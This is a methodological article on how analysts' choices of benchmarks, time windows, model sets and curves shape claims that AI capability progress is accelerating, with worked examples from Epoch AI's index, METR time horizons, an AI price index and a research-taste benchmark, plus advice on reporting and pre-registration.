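| Epoch AI's headline | ECI records from December 2021 | Two joined lines, break date fitted | 1.85 |
| Same scores, from GPT-4 | ECI records from March 2023 | Two joined lines, break at 8 April 2024 | 6.1 |
| Same scores, from LLaMA-65B | ECI records from February 2023 | Two joined lines, break at 8 April 2024 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI's comparison with METR | Logarithm of the time horizon | Break in October 2024 | 1.4 |

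All four ratios exceed 1, so the claim that the index sped up is robust to these changes, but the 90% figure is not. The slope after the break varies only from 15.5 to about 16, and nearly all the variation in the ratios comes from the estimated slope before the break.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a broader analysis, which is the closest published work to a multiverse of the acceleration claim. It asked which curves best predict scores they haven't been fitted to, and Epoch AI repeated the contest on four measures:

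- the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on the enlarged task suite;
- a mathematics index, built from AI models' answers to individual questions in several benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

The analysis used four versions of the data for each measure. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, either by carrying the best score forward until a new record or by drawing a straight line between records. Interpolating corrects for changes in how often developers release models. If they start releasing small updates every month instead of large ones every year, a list of releases gives the recent period more weight, which can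 look like faster progress.

The comparison included eight equations. In the table, y is the score, t is the time since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the others | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| Broken line | A straight line or one break, chosen by BIC | At most one change of rate |
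| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rate rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who keeps updating:

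1. Fit each curve to the releases up to an early cutoff, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Predict the later scores and record the errors.
3. Add the next observation to the data, refit and predict again.
4. Average the errors over all the cutoffs.

The errors can be averaged over the next release only, or over everything within 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon as its main test beforehand, so it could not pick whichever one gave the most striking ranking. It also scored the two release-based datasets in two ways, by release and by day. With the two daily series, this makes six rankings per measure and 24 in all.

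A curve might rank first only because of one lucky release. To check, Epoch AI ranked the curves again after removing each observation in turn or, in the daily series, each block of 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. When a ranking uses 20 or fewer releases, each removal is at least 5% of the trials, so a curve joins the set if it beats the overall winner even once. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. Because it only removes existing releases, it cannot show how the ranking would look if developers had built different models.

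Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

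Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the exception. WeirdML V2 allows an AI model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. If the first reason is right, the acceleration is limited to certain kinds of work, but if the second is right, WeirdML V2 provides little evidence either way.

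### Which choices decide the verdict

The conclusion is the same under all four ways of preparing the data. This suggests that release schedules and minor model variants don't drive the result, but all four versions describe the same AI models, a few dozen at most. Expanding 20 records into hundreds of daily values adds no evidence.

It is still unclear which of the upward-bending curves is best. Epoch AI found that several of them predict well on any individual measure and concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. All the curves imply acceleration, but they give different forecasts. Under the reasoning split, the rate changed once and has been constant since, while under a quadratic or a hyperbola it is still rising.

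Epoch AI constrained five of the eight curves so that they can only bend upwards, and none of the eight is designed to level off. Only the reasoning split and the broken line could have shown a slowdown. The comparison was therefore a fair test of steady progress against acceleration, but a weak test for a plateau like the one Ge and colleagues proposed.

Whether a straight line or an upward-bending curve forecasts better depends on the measure, and the date of the first cutoff may be part of the reason. A straight line fitted to the record ECI scores from GPT-3.5 to June 2024 rises by about 4 points a year and misses o1, which OpenAI released that December, by more than 10 points. No curve fitted to those scores could have predicted reasoning models, but one that bends upwards would miss by less, so errors from late 2024 count heavily against the straight line. The forecasts began in January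 2024 for the time horizon and in September 2024 for the mathematics index. The straight line did better only on WeirdML V2, where the forecasts began in January 2025, four months after reasoning models first came out, and so did not have to predict the effect of their arrival.

A simple check would be to start all four measures in January 2025. If the straight line then did as well on the ECI as on WeirdML V2, the measures would not really disagree, and the evidence for acceleration would come mostly from errors in a few forecasts made in late 2024. A one-off jump would produce those errors even if the rate of progress were the same before and after it.

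The three favourable measures are not independent evidence either. They score many of the same AI models, so an unusually strong release such as o1 raises all of them. They also share subject matter. The mathematics index uses MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, all of which Ho and colleagues list among the ECI's benchmarks. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the ECI covers software too. The ECI also includes WeirdML, so the measures that disagree overlap as well.

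Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes it easy to improve models' performance there with reinforcement learning, and developers have made both fields a priority. Progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

### What later releases can confirm

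Testing curves on later data partly answers the objection that break dates are chosen with hindsight. A curve fitted to an accidental bend in the early scores would forecast later scores badly and rank low. But Epoch AI drew up the list of curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had succeeded. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to fit a separate line to them. Even afterwards, fitting a line to record-setting reasoning models required two of them, and the ECI had only one until o1.

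Releases after the April report provide a cleaner test, although the data are few. Epoch AI updated the ECI trend with data from 1 September 2026, which include two new records, GPT-5.5 Pro (April, 161.7) and Claude Fable 5 (June, 162.5). A line through the 11 earlier record-setting reasoning models predicts 159.4 and 161.1, while a single line through all the records from GPT-4 to March 2026 predicts 158.5 and 160.2. The reasoning line is closer both times, but by only about one point, and the 90% interval for each score is about six points wide. By 2026, the single line is also nearly as steep as the reasoning line because it spans the jump in late 2024, so it is hard to tell from new records which description is right.

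The update provides some evidence against continued acceleration. The record rose at 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. These figures depend on three releases, but Epoch AI also describes the trend since the first reasoning models as linear.

The fitted lines rise by 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for other models, a ratio of 2.2. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, a gain that would have taken almost nine months at the slower rate.

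This ratio compares two types of AI model whose periods overlap. The slower line runs until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That model's score of 137.6 was a record among non-reasoning models, but o1 had already reached 142.7. A comparison of periods would use only the overall records before September 2024. These rise by 2.3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives a ratio of 6.2. Epoch AI also sorted the models partly by hand and, for simplicity, counted every release after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Either comparison is defensible, but an analyst should say which one the ratio describes.

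### Whether the index can detect an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks and 600 AI models spread over ten years, with capabilities rising faster from 2027. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated the index from the scores alone, then fitted two joined lines to the record-setting models, searching for the break date. In their main test, they counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was more than twice as steep as the first.

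With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months if all the AI models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the method detected an eightfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

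The method also detected accelerations in simulations where the rate of progress was constant. Its false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that progress had accelerated by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

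Applied to real scores from 2023 onwards, the method gave a slope of 0.352 units a year before a break in April 2024 and 0.689 after it. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the method's threshold. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. A ratio of 1.95 is hardly different from one of 2.05, so missing the threshold is not evidence against acceleration. But lowering the threshold enough to include 1.95 would raise the false positive rate further.

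The simulations also assumed that progress changes pace on a single date. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous and would need other methods. Its analysis of the 17 records has the same limitation, because it compared the broken line only with a straight one. A smooth upward curve might have fitted just as well, with no break date to explain. The April report addressed this by including smooth curves.

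False alarms would matter if safety rules depended on detecting a break in the trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes a threshold for automated AI research based on whether a new AI model breaks the baseline trend in progress. If regulators used a test with a 38% false positive rate, they would often impose extra safeguards in response to noise. A stricter test would reduce false alarms but could delay the response to a real acceleration.

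### Dependence on the benchmarks

An index could speed up because its mix of benchmarks favours recent AI models. Ho and colleagues recalculated the yearly gain 100 times, each time dropping a random subset of the benchmarks. The median was 0.54 units, almost the same as the 0.55 with every benchmark included, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the average speed does not depend on a few benchmarks. They didn't report how the acceleration ratio changed. It could vary much more, because dropping a benchmark that few early models were tested on could change one slope but not the other.

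They also looked for signs that developers had trained their AI models for particular tests. They split the benchmarks created since 2024 into those that major developers had reported results on and those that no major developer had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. Even if the gap is real and opened entirely between April 2024 and the release of GPT-5, removing it would lower the ratio only from 1.95 to about 1.7. Training for particular tests therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the acceleration, unless it also raised scores on benchmarks that developers don't report.

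The set of benchmarks behind the ECI keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly added benchmarks would feed into the index. All the scores come from one joint fit, so new results can change the scores of old models. Epoch AI says these shifts are slight, but they matter when a few early models determine the slope before the break. Between the December 2025 and September 2026 data, Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3, which makes progress between those two releases look even slower.

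The mix of skills also affects which AI models count as record-setting. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 and led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Leaving out the mathematics benchmarks might have put another model at the top. An analyst could test this by dropping each benchmark in turn, rebuilding the index, identifying the record-setting models again and recalculating the ratio. Each fit takes several seconds, so repeating this for all 38 benchmarks would take a few minutes. Dropping all the mathematics benchmarks together, then all the programming ones, would also show whether the acceleration extends beyond those fields.

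In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, according to its *Our latest work*. The new version is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for every score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also describes a stricter inclusion rule, under which an AI model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The acceleration results described so far all came from the older method, so the analysis needs rerunning. An analyst can now fit the two lines to each plausible set of scores and report the spread of the ratios.

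The intervals for the separate slopes would be misleading, because Epoch AI still fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Both models came out after April 2024, just under 14 months apart, so the 20-point gain between them has no uncertainty. Uncertainty about that gain appears instead in the scores of the other models, including the older ones. The ratio of the slopes avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the units.

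Similar choices affect a more recent claim about a single developer. Globaia reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. The assessment's benchmark trend used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't rerun that analysis with other models or benchmarks, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

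## Judging a headline claim and reporting one's own

Few readers will rerun an analysis, even when the data are public. Most encounter an AI trend as a single number or chart, often in a paper about something else. They can still find out how much the number depends on the analyst's choices, usually with a calculator and figures others have published.

### Checking a single trend figure

1. Recover the specification. Write down the quantity, then the benchmark, window, set of AI models, scale and curve. Captions, footnotes and supplements usually contain most of this.
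2. List the nearest defensible alternatives. For each choice, one or two options that a competent critic would try first are enough.
3. Find the alternative that would change the conclusion. The conclusion is whatever the author uses the number for, so a large change in the number may not matter and a small one may.
4. Check whether the author reported that alternative. If so, judge the reasons for preferring the original. If not, treat the number as one result from a range of unknown width. The author may never have run the alternative, so the omission isn't evidence of concealment.

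### A projection to 2030

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that advanced AI is more dangerous when developed in an economy built around growth. To support the claim that policymakers may underestimate how fast AI is changing, they chart an exponential curve fitted to METR's 80% time horizons from 2019 to 2025. The curve doubles about every seven months, and they extend it to 2030. By then, they write, AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

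The caption gives the data source, years, success rate, scale and doubling time, so most of the specification is easy to recover. A companion chart adds 95% intervals for the doubling times. The caption highlights some OpenAI models but doesn't list which models are in the fit, so the choice of models is a natural one to test first.

Fitting only OpenAI's GPT series, for instance, would leave out the reasoning models o1 and o3 but barely change the rate since GPT-4. In METR's January 2026 table, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is 5.9 doublings in 877 days, or 148 days per doubling. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the table, the horizon doubled every 151 days on average.

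The choice of window matters far more. The projected 200-fold gain over GPT-5 is 7.6 doublings, which would take until early 2030 at seven months each. The next table keeps that end date but replaces the seven-month doubling time with each of the three that METR published in January 2026 for its enlarged task suite.

| Fit begins | Doubling time | Gain over GPT-5 by early 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 310-fold |
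| 2023 | 130.8 days | 5,600-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 340,000-fold |

These figures are rough because METR's doubling times are for the 50% horizon and predate its March correction. All three gains are larger than 200-fold, so a later window would strengthen the argument that policymakers underestimate AI. But the results range over three orders of magnitude, so the projected multiple is of little use for planning.

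A curve with a ceiling would undermine the argument. In forecasts by Ge and colleagues, the simplest such curve predicted later releases poorly. But fitting an exponential cannot show whether exponential growth will last until 2030, because the fit assumes that it will.

The text also describes AI as becoming "more capable" by a multiple that, in the chart, applies to the length of task AI can complete. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts GPT-4's 80% horizon at 35 to 53 seconds. Five thousand times that is 49 to 73 hours. The projection means that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person one to two working weeks. That would be a major change, and it is much easier to picture than a 5,000-fold increase in capability.

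The chart shows a single fitted curve, and the surrounding discussion gives no results for other windows. O'Neill and colleagues could have included METR's alternatives, which were already available by April 2026, the date of a forecast they quote. They do warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. The omission is minor for an illustration in an economics paper, and a sentence giving the range would have fixed it.

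### A main estimate fixed in advance

An author can avoid picking a convenient result by naming the main specification before running any of them. Zhu (2026) did this in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of what AI services cost. The study has two versions with different findings. Unless otherwise stated, the numbers below come from the revised version of November 2026.

Developers charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text. Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following each product over its lifetime, and by that method AI prices fell about 7% a year. The method misses most of the improvement in value, because better AI models tend to arrive as new products at about the price of the old ones. Zhu therefore fits

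log price = α + β · capability + δ(month),

where the capability score comes from 64 benchmarks, combined in much the same way as in the ECI. The month term δ shows how the price of a given level of capability changes over time. The value that buyers place on capability, β, can also change, so he refits the equation in a moving window of 13 months. From each window he keeps only the change in δ between the last two months, then chains these changes into an index.

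This quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 a year on the natural-log scale between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. Since 1 − e^(−0.51) = 0.40, the price of a given capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

Zhu also reports the results of 15 pre-registered specifications, which he had described publicly before estimating anything. In 13 of them, prices fell faster than the agencies' method would show. The two exceptions use a 25-month window, and in the main one prices rise by 0.06 a year. With a 7-month window, they fall by 0.31 a year. Some of this disagreement arises because the indexes cover different periods. Each needs a full window of data before it can give its first monthly change, so the 7-month index starts in July 2024 and the 25-month index in January 2026. The 13-month index didn't fall during 2026 either.

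Buyers may care more about the price of a finished task than the price of a token. Reasoning models use more tokens, so a task can cost more even when each token costs less. To measure the price of a task, Zhu multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks, then fitted the same kind of equation.

| Method | Period | Change per year (log scale) | 95% interval |
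|---|---|---|---|
| 13-month window (pre-specified) | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |
| 7-month window | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| One fit to all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |

The estimated price falls 38% a year in the pre-specified window but more than doubles in the 7-month window. Every interval includes zero, so the data establish neither a fall nor a rise. The 13-month series contains only four monthly changes. The token counts are also weak, because the source measured them once, in July or August 2026, and two thirds of the observations use those counts for earlier months.

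The first version of the study, from September 2026, reported that the price per task had stopped falling. It relied on the 7-month window because the 13-month window had too few monthly changes to meet a preset rule. The revised version withdraws that finding. Anyone who cites the study should say which version they read, because the two abstracts would lead readers to different conclusions about what AI costs to use.

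The study also illustrates why a stable ECI leaderboard does not establish a stable trend. Zhu rebuilt his capability scale without six benchmarks on which AI models from different years scored in suspiciously different ways, perhaps because some had seen the questions in training. The ranking of AI models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But when he treated the capability scores as exact, the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 0.89 to 0.38. Under his pre-specified treatment, which allows for error in the scores, it shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Growth rates depend on the distances between AI models' scores, which can change a great deal while the order stays the same.

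### Sensitivity in a single chart

A report can show how much its result depends on the analysis without long appendices. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) show most of this in one chart in *TasteVal*. They measured how well 20 AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. On each of eight tasks, the model proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments, with a budget of 40 hours on one processor. The agent was the same in every run.

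The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the processor time the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the processor time the AI model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of processor time and the AI model used 20, the multiplier is 2. For frontier AI models, it has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before.

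Each row of the sensitivity chart shows the result of changing one thing and refitting the trend to 1,000 resampled datasets. It gives the median doubling time since the break, the spread of doubling times, and the share of resamples in which a test still detects a break.

| Change to the analysis | Median doubling time | Resamples with a break |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 months | at least 91% |
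| Drop the two newest AI models | 3.0 months | 82% |
| Compare AI models with references further from their own level | 3.0 months | at least 91% |
| Make the two trend lines meet at the break | 2.5 months | at least 91% |
| Every other change | 2.5 to 3.0 months | at least 91% |

The last column is especially useful because a doubling time can stay the same while the evidence for a speed-up disappears. Jaffe and Sherburn also name the largest shifts in the text, so readers don't have to search for them.

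The chart has the usual limitation of changing one thing at a time. Every row also uses the same eight tasks, and the choice of tasks causes most of the uncertainty. The medians therefore differ by only half a month, while the interval for the doubling time is more than three months wide.

The choice of measure changes the conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares the AI model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how long each took. It shows no significant break (p = 0.12) and has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.12 to 2.30, or 4.3 doublings, while the performance multiplier rose from 0.37 to 1.14, or 1.6 doublings.

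Both measures can be right. If scores level off towards the end of a run, a slightly better final score can be equivalent to many hours of processor time. This is another case where the conclusion about whether progress has accelerated depends on a curved scale. The paper handles it well by giving both results in the abstract, so a reader who follows the four steps would find the awkward alternative already reported.

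### What to put in a report

An analyst who runs a full grid can report it in seven parts.

| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| Quantity | One sentence with a unit, such as "days per doubling of the 80% horizon among record-setting AI models" |
| Options | Every option for each choice, with a reason that readers can check |
| Exclusions | The combinations left out and the rule that excluded each |
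| Estimates | All of them, with intervals, in a file that others can download |
| Most influential choice | Its name, and the result under each of its options |
| Code and data | The exact scores used and the code that turns them into the estimates |
| Updates | The dates of future reruns and a log of every change |

Written reasons for the choices in the grid are the main protection against padding or narrowing it. The most influential choice belongs in the abstract, because many readers read only that. For METR's time horizon, one sentence could give the doubling times from the fits starting in 2019 and in 2024.

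Others need the data as well as the code to reproduce an analysis, because web pages and databases change. Zhu collected many of his prices from archived web pages, and a single attempt to download them again recovers only about 57% of the rows, so he released the data he had used and a command that recalculates every reported number. Analysts who use Epoch AI's index should also save the data, because its scores for old AI models change over time. If they save only a link, they may be unable to reproduce the trend a few months later.

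Some data have to stay private. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, keep their tasks secret so that developers can't train AI models on them. Builders of such benchmarks can still publish the score from each run, so others can vary the window, the set of AI models and the curve, but not the tasks.

Trend estimates go out of date quickly, so the grid should be easy to rerun when developers release new AI models. Keeping the grid fixed separates the effect of new data from the effect of new methods. If the analyst later thinks of a better option, they can put it in a second grid and report the results from both. When the benchmark changes as well, the report should include results from the same grid on both versions, as suggested earlier for METR's task suites.

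Frequent reruns add forking paths to the analysis. An analyst who tests for a break at the 5% level after every release and announces the first significant result will report false breaks more than 5% of the time. Setting the test dates in advance and publishing every result, significant or not, lets readers see how many tests were run. The significance threshold should also be stricter to account for the number of planned tests.

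### Pre-specification when the data are already known

Pre-specification works best when the data don't exist yet. In a trend analysis, most of the data already exist, and the analyst has usually seen them plotted. Someone who registers a plan in 2026 to fit METR's time horizons from 2024 onwards already knows that this window gives fast growth. The choice of window still depends on the data, even if the plan was written before the code.

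A plan can still prevent some kinds of selection. Zhu filed his plan after assembling the prices and benchmark scores but before estimating anything, so he knew roughly what the market looked like but not which specification would give the steepest fall. When one treatment of measurement error later gave 0.89 and the registered one gave 0.51, the plan determined which was the main result. Choosing a six-month forecasting horizon in advance helped Epoch AI for the same reason.

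A method fixed in advance can still be a poor one. The registered test for contaminated benchmarks compared AI models released before and after each benchmark came out. It couldn't be used for seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu used to link old and new AI models, because almost every model in the data was newer than the benchmark. The pre-specified 13-month window was also a poor fit for a 16-month per-task series.

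Sometimes an analyst should abandon the analysis plan. Zhu originally ended his main index in August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages rather than archived ones. The index fell sharply that month, but the median change was zero among the 203 AI models with prices in both July and August. Under a rule he had set before inspecting the movement, he should have kept August. He concluded that the fall came from the change of source, so he ended the index in July and reported that he had broken the rule. This reduced the index's yearly fall from 0.73 to 0.51.

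The end date was moved after the results were known, which a plan is supposed to prevent. The change is credible because the reason is specific, both numbers are in the paper, and the headline became less striking. Without the original plan, readers could not have known that the end date had moved. The remaining choices still matter, since starting the index one month later would lower the fall to 0.43.

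Analysts who know the history can make a plan stricter by registering a whole grid instead of a favourite specification, which leaves them less room to benefit from what they know. They can also commit to predictions about unreleased AI models. METR's fits to data from 2019, 2023 and 2024 onward imply that the horizon will double 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 times in a year. Horizons typically scatter around a trend by about a third of a doubling, so the gaps between these predictions are roughly three and four times the scatter. A year of new releases would probably show which window forecasts best, if METR has tasks long enough to measure the new models.
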